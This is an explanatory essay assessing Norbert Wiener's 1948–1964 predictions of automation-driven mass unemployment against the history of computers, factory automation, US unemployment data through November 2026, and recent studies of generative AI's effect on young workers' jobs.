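# Norbert Wiener's predictions about automation and unemployment, and how they turned out

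## What Wiener predicted, and by when

Norbert Wiener (1894–1964) was an American mathematician who taught at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology from 1919. During the Second World War he worked on the mathematics of aiming anti-aircraft guns, and in the following years he founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In work published between 1948 and 1950, he also predicted that computers would soon run factories almost without workers, and that unless society prepared for this, unemployment would exceed that of the Depression of the 1930s.

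Wiener called the coming change a second industrial revolution. He expected it to replace routine human judgement with machines, as the first, in his account, had replaced human muscle with engines. Historians often use the phrase differently, for the age of steel and electricity in the late nineteenth century.

### Feedback and the factory without employees

Wiener's forecast rests on feedback, in which a machine measures the result of its own action and uses the measurement to correct what it does next. One of his examples was the governor on James Watt's steam engine, in which weighted balls spin with the engine. If the load comes off and the engine begins to race, the balls swing upward and move a lever that partly closes the steam supply, which slows the engine. A ship's steering engine applies the same principle to position. It measures the gap between the tiller and a part moved by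 the helmsman's wheel, and admits steam in whichever direction closes the gap. This lets one man easily do work that was difficult for a whole crew.

Automation here means the control of production or office work by machines that sense results and correct themselves, with little human intervention. Self-correcting machines were not new in 1950; the physicist James Clerk Maxwell had worked out the mathematics of the governor in 1868. An automatic screw machine, however, could only make screws. According to Wiener (1950), in *The Human Use of Human Beings*, vacuum tubes and a theory of how machines pass messages to one another now allowed engineers to design automatic control for almost any process.

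Wiener described such a factory most concisely in a letter of 13 August 1949 to Walter Reuther, head of the American auto workers' union. A leading industrial corporation had asked Wiener whether it should start making control mechanisms. He declined to advise the company, but told the union what his technical advice would have been. The letter circulates online as *Father of Cybernetics Norbert Wiener's Letter to UAW President Walter Reuther* (1949), and the Walter P. Reuther Library at Wayne State University holds copies of the two men's correspondence.

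In Wiener's design, photoelectric cells, thermometers and other instruments take readings, and a reading device turns these into numbers for a small, cheap, fast computer. The computer's numerical output turns shafts and drives other machinery. Sensors then detect where the shafts have actually moved and feed this back to the computer. A tape carries the instructions (Wiener called programming "taping"), so manufacturers could mass-produce one type of machine and adapt it to each industry. The result would be a factory without employees, and his example to Reuther was the automobile assembly line.

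In the book Wiener addressed the practical objections, the most obvious being cost. The largest computers then cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, mostly, he thought, because nearly every one was a new design. Built in batches of ten or twenty, such a machine might cost tens of thousands, and a smaller one, good enough to control a factory, a few thousand. Programming needed an expensive specialist, but only once for each plant. For assembly work done by hand, he suggested leaving smooth metal lugs on the car frame as reference points. A photoelectric device would steer the drill or riveter towards a spot of paint, and the tool would then settle against the lug. He expected much office work to be automated too, with cost data running straight from the assembly line into the computer and correspondence arriving on punched cards.

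### The forecast from 1947 to 1950

In the introduction to his first book on the subject, *Cybernetics* (Wiener, 1948), which he dated November 1947, Wiener described the first industrial revolution as the devaluation of the human arm. He wrote that no wage was low enough for an American pick-and-shovel labourer to compete with a steam shovel. The new revolution would devalue the brain, "at least in its simpler and more routine decisions". Skilled scientists and administrators might survive it, as skilled carpenters and dressmakers had to some degree survived the first. But once the change was complete, the average person "of mediocre attainments or less" would have nothing to sell that anyone would pay for. Most readers now meet this passage in the second edition of 1961, but *Time*'s review "In Man's Image" quoted it in December 1948, which shows that it was already in the first.

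Wiener gave no dates for these predictions in *Cybernetics*. He wrote only that how soon the automatic factory arrived depended on the country's willingness to put the kind of effort into it that had gone into radar during the war. He later based his shortest timelines on that comparison.

Wiener first gave dates in his letter to Reuther. He offered as "a guess" that a critical situation was bound to arise "under any condition" within some ten to twenty years, or between 1959 and 1969. If war suddenly forced industry to replace workers called up by the armed forces, he thought a concentrated engineering effort might well lead to large-scale industrial unemployment within two years.

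In the same year, Lester Markel, the Sunday editor of *The New York Times*, invited Wiener to describe what the ultimate machine age would be like. The essay never ran. According to *In 1949, He Imagined an Age of Robots* (Markoff, 2013), Markel disliked the first draft and Wiener rewrote it. The editors then wanted the first draft back to merge the two, but Wiener was travelling in Mexico by then and dropped the project. Anders Fernstedt, an independent scholar, came across the typescript in the MIT archives in December 2012. The archives have since put their eight-page copy of *The Machine Age* (1949) online.

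In the excerpts that Markoff published, Wiener was vaguer about timing than he had been with Reuther and harsher about the outcome. He wrote that the machines were "on the verge of being built" and could reduce the economic value of the routine factory employee until he was "not worth hiring at any price". His often-quoted prediction of "an industrial revolution of unmitigated cruelty" was conditional on owners combining the new machines with the value that the existing factory system placed on human beings. Wiener also admitted that nobody could state the machines' economic limits without more experience of them.

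*The Human Use of Human Beings*, Wiener's popular account of cybernetics, came out in August 1950. Many copies dated 1950 reproduce the revised text of 1954, but the Brooklyn Daily Eagle (1950) quoted the central forecast three days before publication, so the predictions that follow were in the first edition. Wiener expected the new tools to take ten or twenty years "to come into their own", barring violent political change or another great war. A war with Russia would bring the automatic age into full swing in less than five. If the nation misused the machines, the depression of the 1930s would look like a "pleasant joke" by comparison.

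Wiener gave the same long estimate in the letter and the book, but for different events. In the 1949 letter he applied it to a crisis, and in the 1950 book to the spread of the tools, with unemployment to follow during what he called the intermediate period of their introduction. In the letter, then, he predicted mass unemployment by 1969 at the latest, while the wording of the book allows for it to come somewhat later.

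Wiener's wartime estimate assumed a war with a major power that would place serious demands on the infantry, and therefore on the supply of men. He based the estimate on radar, which had taken roughly two years to become effective on the battlefield. He judged that automatic control was about as developed as radar had been in 1939. The radio amateurs, mathematicians and physicists who had become radar engineers were still available, as was the younger generation they had trained. He therefore expected the automatic factory to take about two years as well. He expected the know-how to be common property after the war, when industrialists could also buy the government's surplus equipment.

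He repeated the warning at a Manhattan dinner of the Society for the Advancement of Management in 1950. He told the managers that machines would fill the places of men who had gone to fight, and would keep those places afterwards because they were cheaper and more efficient. Time reported that people had often dismissed him as an alarmist, but that this time nobody laughed. A vice-president of Remington Rand, which made the UNIVAC computer, disagreed about the speed of the change, arguing that new tools had always won acceptance gradually. Luther Gulick, president of the Institute of Public Administration, was more worried. He estimated that the machines could replace 78.4% of the men in factories with more than 100 employees and 16.5% of white-collar staff, some 7.5 million workers within ten years. Wiener himself gave no figure for job losses or the unemployment rate, and the only comparison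 he offered was with the Depression.

### Conditions and exemptions

These predictions about automatic machines assumed a particular way of doing business. Wiener told Reuther that the unemployment would be disastrous "in the hands of the present industrial set-up". In the book, he expected firms to buy whatever tools promised an immediate profit, resist any role for government, and leave the public to deal with the damage. His slave-labour argument connects this behaviour to mass unemployment. He held that an automatic machine is the economic equivalent of a slave, and that workers who compete with it must accept the economic conditions of slaves. In *Cybernetics* he had called "competition" the key word of this statement.

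In *Cybernetics*, Wiener called for a society based on values other than buying and selling, and he expected that reaching it would take a good deal of planning and struggle. He gave Reuther two more practical options. The union could help produce the machines itself and secure the profits for an organisation that worked for the benefit of labour, or it could try to suppress the idea. Wiener offered to support either course without payment. He did not think staying silent would achieve anything, since other engineers would soon arrive at the same design. His forecast was partly a warning, which makes it harder to test, since a predicted disaster may not happen either because the reasoning was wrong or because people acted in time.

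In the 1954 text, Wiener did not expect judgement-replacing machinery in the corner grocery or the corner garage. A small business could not afford the capital cost, and its work varied so much that nearly every job would need a new program. He thought farm labourers were partly protected by the size of the fields, the variety of crops and the weather. He saw no such protection in wholesale grocery or car manufacturing, or for clerks, because the machine "plays no favorites between manual labor and white-collar labor".

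Wiener was undecided about the long run. He thought repetitive factory work was so deadening that its disappearance might be a good thing and a source of leisure. He had already written this in the first edition, as quoted in the Brooklyn Daily Eagle. By 1954 he had added that the leisure might yield results as trivial as most of what radio and the movies had produced. He called questions of timing "largely economic matters, on which I am not an expert", but he called the unemployment itself "perfectly clear", although that is just as much an economic matter.

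### What he changed later

The 1954 edition is gentler in tone. Steve Heims, a physicist turned historian who introduced a 1989 reprint, called it more philosophical and less political, and missed the bluntness of the original. He suspected that the political climate of the McCarthy years had made the publisher prefer a different focus, and he noted that Wiener was busy with other projects and paid little attention to the revision. In a new ending to the chapter on industry, Wiener wrote that he had since attended two large meetings with business managers, had found many of them alert to the social dangers, and no longer felt "as thoroughly pessimistic" as in 1950.

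Wiener kept the forecast itself in the 1954 edition. He repeated the comparison with the Depression and the estimate of ten to twenty years in almost the same words, without adjusting for the four years that had passed. The fair window for the forecast runs from 1949 or 1950 to about 1970, not to 1974, because the estimate was already four or five years old when the later edition appeared.

In December 1959 he gave a lecture in Chicago that was meant to take stock of his predictions and their social consequences. The published version, Wiener's *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), is mostly about a different danger, that machines that learn may act faster than their makers can understand or stop them. His one factory example is a bottle plant whose owner programs it for maximum output and goes bankrupt because it makes bottles he can't sell. Wiener did not withdraw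 his employment forecast in the paper or give it a new date.

By the early 1960s Wiener evidently believed that events were proving him right. In the 1961 preface to *Cybernetics* he wrote that the social dangers he had warned of had "risen well above the horizon". Two years later, in *God and Golem, Inc.*, he declared, without citing statistics, that unemployment from automatic machinery was "no longer conjectural" and had become a vital difficulty of modern society.

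Wiener last addressed the subject in February 1964, a few weeks before he died, in an interview published as U.S. News & World Report's *Machines Smarter Than Men?* Asked whether future machines would take away many more jobs, he answered, "They will." So society, he said, could no longer value a man by the job he did. He argued that a modern automatic factory could produce more than its whole market could consume, and that automatic production was no longer compatible with laissez-faire. He also thought that people were using computers intelligently in only about 10 per cent of cases, which seems slightly at odds with the idea that the machines were already displacing workers on a large scale.

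### Five claims to check

1. Automatic control tools come into their own in industry within ten to twenty years, by about 1970. Wiener wrote this in 1950, on condition that no great war or violent political change intervened.
2. A critical unemployment situation arises within ten to twenty years of 1949. In 1950 he added that it would be worse than the Depression of the 1930s. The condition is that industry goes on treating the machines purely as a source of profit.
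3. A major war that drains manpower from industry brings large-scale industrial unemployment within two years (1949), or puts the automatic age in full swing in less than five (1950).
4. As the new tools arrive, demand for purely repetitive factory labour ends abruptly and for good, and routine office work follows. This is the wording of 1954, with small shops and garages exempt and farm labourers partly so.
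5. Once the second industrial revolution is complete, the average person has no labour to sell that anyone would pay for. Wiener published this in 1948 without a date, for a society that values people by what they can sell, and he allowed that skilled scientists and administrators might escape.

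## What happened to machines and jobs after 1950

Computers spread through American offices within the ten to twenty years that Wiener allowed, but by 1970 they ran very few factories. The annual unemployment rate stayed below 7% throughout that period, and it has not come near its Depression level since.

### Computers in the office

At the managers' dinner in 1950, Remington Rand's vice-president said that a UNIVAC could work out the pay of 10,000 employees in 40 minutes, Time reported. Companies at first thought computers too expensive and unreliable, and government agencies tried them before business did. *Some Recent Developments in Digital Control Systems* (Grabbe, 1957) reported that businesses were using more than 600 computers by February 1957. *Technological Trends in Major American Industries* (Bureau of Labor Statistics, 1966) cited an unofficial estimate of about 25,000 in the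 country by mid-1965. Most of them belonged to the federal government, insurers, banks, and the aerospace, electrical and car industries, which used them mainly for accounting, billing and stock control.

Wiener's timing was good here, but he expected routine office work to end, and it did not. Between 1957 and 1964, employment rose by about 27% in banking and 10% in insurance, two of the industries with the most computers. It might have risen faster without computers.

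### Computers in the factory

In Wiener's automatic factory, the computer moved the controls itself, which engineers call closed-loop control. Refineries and chemical plants already used ordinary feedback devices to open and close valves, and the new step was to have a computer control those devices.

Texaco introduced partial computer control at its refinery in Port Arthur, Texas, in March 1959. Bennett (2002), in *Control and the Digital Computer*, describes it as the first industrial control system based on a digital computer. The computer took 103 measurements from the plant. Of its 14 outputs, five set the reactor's feed valves directly, while the other nine only changed the targets of conventional controllers. Monsanto tried full computer control at a Texas chemical plant for three months in 1962. In November 1962, the British company ICI started up a soda ash plant in Lancashire in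 which one computer handled 98 control loops, and it ran for three years.

American industry had about 400 process-control computers by early 1965, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Fewer than a dozen closed-loop systems were in operation or under test. Usually, the computer did the calculations and a human operator set the controls. Bennett counts more than 1,000 digital computers in industrial control by 1965, apparently using a broader definition. He too finds it hard to say how many controlled anything directly.

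Williams (1969), in *Interface Requirements, Transducers, and Computers for On-Line Systems*, wrote that the technology was held back because companies did not trust the computers to keep running and paid for conventional controllers as backup. A computer could have saved about $1,000 per control loop without this backup, but with it the system cost about $250 more per loop than the equipment it was supposed to replace. Engineers had also consistently underestimated the size and complexity of the programs, and too few people could write them. Wiener had treated programming as a one-time cost for each plant.

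Wiener did better on the price of computers, which he had put at a few thousand dollars. In 1959 the Digital Equipment Corporation's first computer cost $120,000, and the company sold about fifty. Its PDP-8 of 1965 cost $18,000, and it sold more than 50,000. The PDP-8 came fifteen years after Wiener's book and cost several times his figure, but he was right that small, standardised computers would become cheap.

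### The automatic car factory

The nearest thing to Wiener's "taping" was the numerically controlled machine tool, which cuts or drills metal by following coded instructions on tape or punched cards. According to *CIM Diffusion* (Tchijov, 1987), these tools went on sale in 1955. In 1965, about 7,000 of American industry's roughly 2 million machine tools were numerically controlled. The car industry, with about 76,000 machine tools installed, received only 194 numerically controlled ones between 1954 and 1963. These tools suited small batches of varied parts, but car makers worked in huge volumes.

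Car makers did automate a good deal by other means. They machined engine blocks on transfer lines, which carry a part automatically from one cutting station to the next. In one plant, a machine with one operator made 3 million piston-rod assemblies a year and replaced a line of 20 men. But final assembly was still mostly manual in 1965, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics expected it to stay that way, because the growing number of models and optional extras made it hard to mechanise. Wiener had thought that varied work would protect the corner garage from automation, and it protected the assembly line as well. The car companies that answered a 1965 survey owned 382 computers, which they used mainly for accounts, payroll, stock control, planning and engineering calculations.

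General Motors installed the first industrial robot, the Unimate, at a plant near Trenton, New Jersey, in 1961. It picked red-hot door handles off a line and dropped them into cooling liquid, a job the workers were glad to lose. It repeated stored movements and could not see what it was picking up. According to The American Interest, labour was plentiful and manufacturers did not want to pay for an unproven machine, so the American robot industry faded and Japan took the lead. By 1970, some parts of Wiener's car factory existed, but no company had a fully automatic assembly line.

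Automation spread faster once microprocessors arrived in the 1970s. A numerically controlled lathe cost about ten times as much as an ordinary one at the start of that decade, but only about four times as much by 1985. Even so, Tchijov found that only 4.7% of the machine tools in American metalworking were numerically controlled in 1983. Among tools less than five years old, the share was 17.3%. These percentages understate the change somewhat, because companies bought the new tools for their more expensive work. Numerically controlled tools made up about 6% of the machine tools American manufacturers produced, but 45% of their value.

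Robots now do most of the welding and painting in large car plants, while people still do most of the final assembly. More than 75 years after Wiener's letter to Reuther, the factory without employees exists only in part. The linguist Mark Liberman (2016), in *AI panics*, thinks Wiener seriously underestimated how hard it would be to make machines recognise patterns, to control complex mechanisms, and to combine the two. One of his readers replied that Wiener was not far off, citing the General Motors robot of 1961 and Fiat's robot-built cars of 1979. The record of the 1960s supports Liberman's view. Wiener had regarded the problem of machine sense organs as already solved.

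### Gulick's 7.5 million workers

In 1950 Luther Gulick estimated that machines would replace some 7.5 million workers within ten years, a forecast that is easier to check than Wiener's. The closest official figure is a Bureau of Labor Statistics estimate, reported in Commentary's *Automation and the State*, that technological advance eliminated more than a million manufacturing jobs between 1953 and 1959. At that pace, the loss over a decade would be around 1.7 million jobs, less than a quarter of Gulick's number. The bureau's estimate leaves out offices but includes the effects of every kind of new technology.

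Gulick would be too cautious under a looser definition of "replaced". *Technology and the American Economy* (1966), by the National Commission on Technology, Automation and Economic Progress, reports that output per hour of work rose by about 2.8% a year across the economy after the war. At that rate, the country could have produced its 1950 output in 1960 with roughly 14 million fewer workers. But most of this gain came from better versions of familiar machinery and from changes such as the mechanisation of farms. Intelligent machines can have contributed very little, since business had only about 600 computers in 1957. Total employment rose from 58.9 million to 65.8 million over the decade.

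Gulick also thought that the machines could replace 78.4% of the men in larger factories. Cuts that large were possible on particular jobs, as the piston-rod machine shows, but the estimate was far too high for factories as a whole. Fifteen years later, engineers were still testing closed-loop control and people were still assembling cars.

### Unemployment from the Depression to November 2026

In 1933, during the Depression, 12.83 million Americans were unemployed, or 24.9% of the labour force, according to the official table *Civilian population and labor force, 1929–94*. The figures below for 1949 to 2010 come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment status of the civilian noninstitutional population, 1941 to date*. Those for 2020 come from its successor table, which begins in 1955, and the last row comes from the Bureau's *The Employment Situation* (2026). The employment-population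 ratio is the share of the adult population that has a job.

| Year | Unemployed (millions) | Unemployment rate | Employment-population ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1933 | 12.8 | 24.9% | – |
| 1949 | 3.6 | 5.9% | 55.4% |
| 1950 | 3.3 | 5.3% | 56.1% |
| 1953 | 1.8 | 2.9% | 57.1% |
| 1958 | 4.6 | 6.8% | 55.4% |
| 1961 | 4.7 | 6.7% | 55.4% |
| 1969 | 2.8 | 3.5% | 58.0% |
| 1982 | 10.7 | 9.7% | 57.8% |
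| 2009 | 14.3 | 9.3% | 59.3% |
| 2010 | 14.8 | 9.6% | 58.5% |
| 2020 | 12.9 | 8.1% | 56.8% |
| November 2026 | 6.9 | 4.0% | 59.3% |

The 1933 figures cover people aged 14 and over, while the later figures cover people aged 16 and over, which makes little difference to a gap this large.

Annual unemployment during the period Wiener's forecast covered peaked at 6.8% in 1958. For a while the trend seemed to support him, because each recovery after the Korean War left more people unemployed than the one before. The rate fell to 4.1% in 1956 but only to 5.5% in 1959 and 1960. In 1963, when he declared that unemployment from automatic machinery was no longer conjectural, the overall rate was 5.7%. It then fell almost every year, reaching 3.5% in 1969, the last year of the period he gave for the crisis in his letter to Reuther.

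The worst years since then have had other obvious causes: very high interest rates in 1982, a financial crisis in 2009 and 2010, and a pandemic in 2020. The number of unemployed reached a record 22.5 million in April 2020, according to CEIC's *United States Current Population Survey*, but that year's average unemployment rate was only a third of the 1933 rate.

In November 2026, 6.9 million people were unemployed in a labour force of 170.5 million. An unemployment rate of 25% would have meant about 42.6 million.

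### The war condition

Wiener's shortest forecasts, of two years and of less than five, assumed a major war. The Korean War began in June 1950, before his book was published. Unemployment fell from 5.3% in 1950 to 2.9% in 1953. It rose to 5.5% in 1954, after the fighting ended, and fell to 4.4% in 1955.

This is only a partial test, because the Korean War did not take men out of industry on the scale that the Second World War had. Between 1941 and 1944, the civilian population aged 14 and over shrank by 6.7 million as the armed forces grew. In 1951, the only year of the Korean War in which the civilian population fell, it fell by about 400,000. Employers did not have to replace a large part of their workforce, and they could not yet buy machines that would have let them do so.

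The United States did make an engineering effort on computers comparable in spirit to the wartime work on radar, but for air defence and missiles. IBM built 56 giant computers for the SAGE air-defence system, at $30 million each, and the first went into service around 1956. Some of this work later reached industry. The Ramo-Wooldridge company, which supplied Texaco's computer, had worked on ballistic missiles since 1953 and began the refinery project in 1956 because it wanted civilian business. That project took about three years, even with an experienced military contractor and a plant already full of instruments. Wiener's estimate of two years for industry in general therefore looks much too short, although no government ever tried the crash programme he described.

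### What the unemployment rate leaves out

The unemployment rate counts people without jobs only if they are looking for work, so it could be low even if machines had driven millions of people to give up looking.

There is little sign of the unemployment Wiener predicted in the total number of jobs. Employment grew from 58.9 million in 1950 to 77.9 million in 1969 and 163.6 million in November 2026. The population grew too, but the employment-population ratio was higher in 1969 than in 1950, and it is still above its 1950 level. The ratio peaked at 64.4% in 2000 and has fallen since, partly because the population has aged and the ratio counts retired people as not employed.

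Women's entry into paid work complicates the comparison, because it raised the overall ratio while the share of men with jobs was falling. About 86% of men were in the labour force in 1950 and 77.0% in 1981, according to the government's table *Employment status of the civilian noninstitutional population 16 years and over*. Over the same period the share of women rose from about 34% to 52%. Longer schooling and earlier retirement explain part of the fall among men, but they can explain little of it among those aged 25 to 54. Participation in that group fell from about 97% in the 1950s to about 89% in the 2020s. Economists have suggested several causes, including disability benefits, criminal records and weaker demand for men without degrees. Automation is probably one reason for the weaker demand. Even if automation had caused the whole fall, it would account for roughly 5 million men, whereas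 a 25% unemployment rate in November 2026 would have required almost 36 million more unemployed people.

That month, besides the 6.9 million unemployed, 5.5 million people outside the labour force said they wanted a job, and 4.5 million were working part-time because they could not get full-time work. Counting all of them raises the rate to about 9.6%, still far below the 1933 figure, which did not include the last two groups.

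The unemployment rate fell from 4.5% to 4.0% in the year to November 2026, but this is less encouraging than it looks because the number of people with jobs also fell slightly and about 2.2 million more people were outside the labour force. The bureau revises its population estimates each January, which may account for part of this shift. The figures do not show whether AI contributed to it.

Wiener's forecast came closest to being right in particular industries. Coal mining lost 46% of its jobs between 1947 and 1954. Between 1957 and 1964, the railways lost about a third of theirs, and oil refining, where computer control began, lost 26%. But refining lost only 40,000 jobs, and most of the losses in all three industries came from ordinary mechanisation or falling demand.

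Employment in the car industry fell from 917,300 in 1953 to 606,500 in the recession year of 1958, then recovered to 846,900 in the first half of 1965. Between 1957 and 1964, factory sales of vehicles rose by 3.7% a year while employment fell by 0.3% a year, so the industry was using less labour per vehicle. It employs about a million people today, on a slightly different definition. That is more than in 1953, but the industry's share of all American jobs has fallen from 1.5% to about 0.6%.

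Manufacturing provided about three in ten payroll jobs in 1950 and provides about 8% now. Its share fell even while the number of factory jobs rose, with interruptions, to a peak of about 19.5 million in 1979. The number fell most steeply between 2000 and 2010, from about 17 million to 11.5 million, while imports from China were surging and the country went through two recessions. Automation reduced the labour needed for each product, but these totals do not distinguish its effect on jobs from that of trade. The decline has not been continuous, and factories added 117,000 jobs between December 2025 and November 2026.

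Japanese manufacturers adopted robots much faster than American ones did, but Japan's unemployment rate has never averaged more than 5.5% in a year since its present labour survey began in the 1950s.

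## Why competition with machines did not bring mass unemployment

The late arrival of the machines explains only part of Wiener's error. Automation did spread in the end, and mass unemployment still did not follow. So something must also have been wrong with his slave-labour argument, which held that anyone who competes with an automatic machine must accept the economic conditions of a slave. Wiener stated it in a few sentences. To lead from there to mass unemployment, it needs four premises:

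1. A machine can do the worker's whole job.
2. The machine costs less than a wage the worker can live on.
3. The worker has no other labour to sell at a living wage.
4. Neither growing demand nor government policy makes up for the lost work.

If all four were true of most workers, Wiener's conclusion would follow.

### Whole jobs and parts of jobs

Machines have usually taken over some of the tasks in a job and left the rest to people. *How Computer Automation Affects Occupations* (2016), by the economist James Bessen, tracked the roughly 270 occupations in the 1950 census through to 2010. Most still existed, and Bessen attributed only one disappearance mainly to automation, that of the lift operator. Boarding-house keepers vanished because demand for their rooms fell, and telegraph operators because the telegraph became obsolete. This is a lenient test, since an occupation counts as surviving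 even if machines do most of its work. Telephone operators, for example, were still on the list decades after automatic exchanges had taken over most of their calls.

The cost of machines also protected workers. As long as a machine costs more than a person needs to live on, the person can keep the job by accepting lower pay. In the process plants that Williams studied in the 1960s, computer control with its backup equipment cost more than conventional controllers alone. Employers did use machines for single tasks, such as making piston rods, where they were often far cheaper than people. But a cheap machine that does half of a job makes the worker more productive, and the effect on employment depends on how much more customers buy.

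### When cheaper cars mean more car workers

Suppose 100 workers make 100 cars. Automation then halves the labour needed for each car, and the price halves too. If buyers still wanted only 100 cars, 50 workers would lose their jobs. But sales usually rise when the price falls. The price elasticity of demand is roughly the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1%. With a constant elasticity *e*, halving the price multiplies sales by 2^*e*. Each car now needs half a worker, so employment is 100 × 2^*e* ÷ 2.

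| Elasticity | Cars sold | Workers employed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 141 | 71 |
| 1 | 200 | 100 |
| 1.5 | 283 | 141 |

The halved price is an optimistic assumption. If wages make up only half the cost of a car and the other costs stay the same, halving the labour cuts the price by a quarter. At an elasticity of 1.5, employment then falls from 100 jobs to 77, and keeping all 100 would require an elasticity of about 2.4. Acemoglu and Restrepo, two economists who study automation, use the term "so-so technologies" for machines that replace workers without lowering costs much, such as automated customer service. These are worse for employment than machines that lower costs a lot.

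Bessen's best-known example of elastic demand is cotton weaving. During the nineteenth century, machines eliminated about 98% of the labour needed to weave a yard of cloth. Yet the number of American factory weavers grew, because people who had owned very few clothes bought many more. Once people had plenty of clothes, further automation reduced employment.

Even where demand is inelastic, a loss of jobs in one industry is not an equal loss to the whole economy. At an elasticity of 0.5, 29 car workers lose their jobs, but buyers also spend 29% less on cars and can spend that money elsewhere. The forum post *Norbert Wiener on automation and unemployment* quotes a simple version of this reply to Wiener. If a hot dog takes two units of labour and a bun takes one, 30 units of labour make ten of each. If the labour in a hot dog halves, the same 30 units make 15 of each. The reply assumes that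 people want the extra hot dogs and that hot-dog makers can easily become bakers. The second assumption is often harder to meet.

### New tasks

Displaced workers can also find work that did not exist before. Economists use "displacement" for the labour demand lost when machines take over tasks, and "reinstatement" for the demand gained when new tasks for people appear. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo estimated both for the American private sector in a 2019 paper, which NBER's *New Insights on Past and Present Impacts of Automation* summarises. They looked for changes in the share of each industry's income going to workers that changes in wages and capital costs could not explain, and counted unexplained falls as displacement and unexplained rises as reinstatement.

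| Average change per year | 1947–1987 | 1987–2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Displacement | −0.48% | −0.70% |
| Reinstatement | +0.47% | +0.35% |
| Productivity effect | +2.4% | +1.54% |
| Total wages per head of population | +2.5% | +1.33% |

In the first four decades, which include all of Wiener's forecast window, new tasks almost exactly offset the lost ones, and rising productivity increased the demand for labour. After 1987, displacement sped up and the creation of new tasks slowed, which reduced the demand for labour by about 10% over thirty years. In manufacturing alone, displacement came to about 30%. These estimates are indirect because Acemoglu and Restrepo did not observe the tasks themselves. Their method may therefore count other things that shrink workers' share of income, such as weaker unions, as displacement. The figures also describe total pay, which can fall without anyone losing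 a job.

In *New Frontiers* (2024), David Autor and colleagues estimated that about 60% of workers in 2018 were in kinds of work that had appeared since 1940. They compared successive editions of the Census Bureau's index of job titles, which the bureau updates as people report new ones. Some of the new titles may be old jobs under new names, but that seems unlikely to account for most of them. Before 1980, much of the new work was in middle-paid factory and office jobs. Since then, it has been mostly in well-paid professions and, to a lesser extent, in low-paid services.

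### Comparative advantage and the horse

Even if new tasks stop appearing, or machines do those as well, comparative advantage gives economists a more general reason to expect that people would still find some work. Suppose that in an hour a machine can make 100 shirts or cook 10 meals, while a person can make one shirt or cook one meal. The machine is better at both, but each meal it cooks means ten fewer shirts, while each meal the person cooks means only one fewer. As long as machine time is scarce, it makes sense to leave the cooking to people.

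This guarantees some wage, but not a living one. Suppose a machine cooks ten meals in an hour and a person cooks one. If machine time costs $200 an hour, each machine-cooked meal costs $20 (ignoring ingredients), and the person can earn up to $20 an hour. If machine time falls to $10 an hour, the meal costs $1 and the person can earn at most $1 an hour. The price of machine time sets a ceiling on the wage, which is what Wiener meant by accepting the conditions of a slave. Where the legal minimum wage is above that ceiling, the result is unemployment.

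A commenter on the forum post made the same objection, suggesting that the wage in a perfectly efficient market might be "a penny an hour", and compared workers with horses. American farms had about 25 million horses and mules in 1920 and about 3 million in 1960. A horse could still pull a cart, but its work no longer covered the cost of its feed. The comparison has limits, because workers, unlike horses, can learn a new trade, own machines and vote for a government that will support them. Still, it is a good argument against the claim that comparative advantage alone refutes Wiener. Workers were protected after 1950 because machines could not do most of their tasks at any price.

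### Weak demand or automation?

In the early 1960s, when each recovery was leaving more people out of work than the last, economists disagreed about whether automation was to blame. President Kennedy's Council of Economic Advisers, under Walter Heller, thought people and companies were spending too little, and recommended a tax cut. Charles Killingsworth, a labour economist at Michigan State University, told a Senate subcommittee in 1963 that automation was shifting demand from less educated to more educated workers. He pointed out that unemployment had risen since 1950 among the men with the least schooling and fallen among college graduates. He expected employers to run short of educated workers long before a tax cut could bring unemployment down to 4%.

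Congress cut taxes in February 1964, and the unemployment rate fell from 5.7% in 1963 to 3.8% in 1966. Automation continued during those years, so the fall was strong evidence for Heller's side. However, the effect of the tax cut is hard to separate from that of the Vietnam War, which from 1965 increased government spending and took young men out of the labour market.

The National Commission on Technology, Automation and Economic Progress reported in the middle of this boom, in February 1966. Its members included the economist Robert Solow, IBM head Thomas Watson Jr., and Walter Reuther, the union leader Wiener had written to in 1949. They concluded that technological change strongly influenced who lost their jobs, but that total demand mainly determined how many people were unemployed and for how long. "Technology eliminates jobs, not work," they wrote. They blamed the high unemployment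 of the preceding decade on demand that had grown too slowly to keep up with productivity and the labour force.

The commission recommended 500,000 public-service jobs for people who could not find other work, and a guaranteed minimum income. Congress adopted neither at the time, but the government did use taxes and spending to support demand.

### Lower pay for routine work

Competition with machines did hurt some workers much as Wiener had expected, mainly from about 1980. Autor reported in *Why Are There Still So Many Jobs?* (2015) that sales, office, craft and machine-operating jobs, which paid middling wages and often involved routine tasks, fell from 60% of American employment in 1979 to 46% in 2012. Employment grew in better-paid professional work and in worse-paid services such as cleaning and personal care, a pattern economists call polarisation.

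Less educated men did worst, and by the late 2010s men without a high-school diploma earned about 15% less in real terms than in 1980. Acemoglu and Restrepo divided American workers into 500 groups by education, sex, age, race and birthplace, and found that wages did worst in the groups that had lost the most tasks. They attributed 50% to 70% of the change in the wage structure from 1980 to 2016 to this loss of tasks, but the estimate depends heavily on how they measured it. Robots, specialised software and dedicated machinery accounted for only 45% of the changes in industries' labour shares.

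In a separate study, they compared local labour markets and estimated that one extra robot per thousand workers lowered the employment-population ratio by about 0.2 percentage points and wages by about 0.4%. So machines did reduce the price of routine labour. Most of the people affected took worse-paid jobs or left the labour force, and relatively few stayed unemployed.

### Can AI do the whole job?

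Generative AI, which produces text, computer code and images, can handle much of the office work that earlier machines could not. That brings it closer to what Wiener meant by devaluing the brain. But *Labor market impacts of AI*, published in March 2026 by Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, reported that actual use covered only a fraction of the tasks AI could feasibly do. Employment figures therefore reflect how companies have used AI so far, which may be well short of what it can do.

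The most detailed evidence that AI is replacing people concerns young workers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used payroll records from ADP covering 3.5 to 5 million employees a month. They ranked occupations by exposure to AI, meaning how far language models could take over or assist with their tasks. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the most exposed two-fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the rest. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others. They found no comparable gap for experienced workers and no sign of widespread job losses across the economy.

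Companies were mostly hiring fewer beginners, not dismissing more of them. The decline was concentrated in occupations where people used AI to automate tasks, while employment was flat or rising where they used it mainly to help them work. This looks like partial automation, in which AI does enough of a beginner's tasks that a company needs fewer beginners, and experienced staff do the rest.

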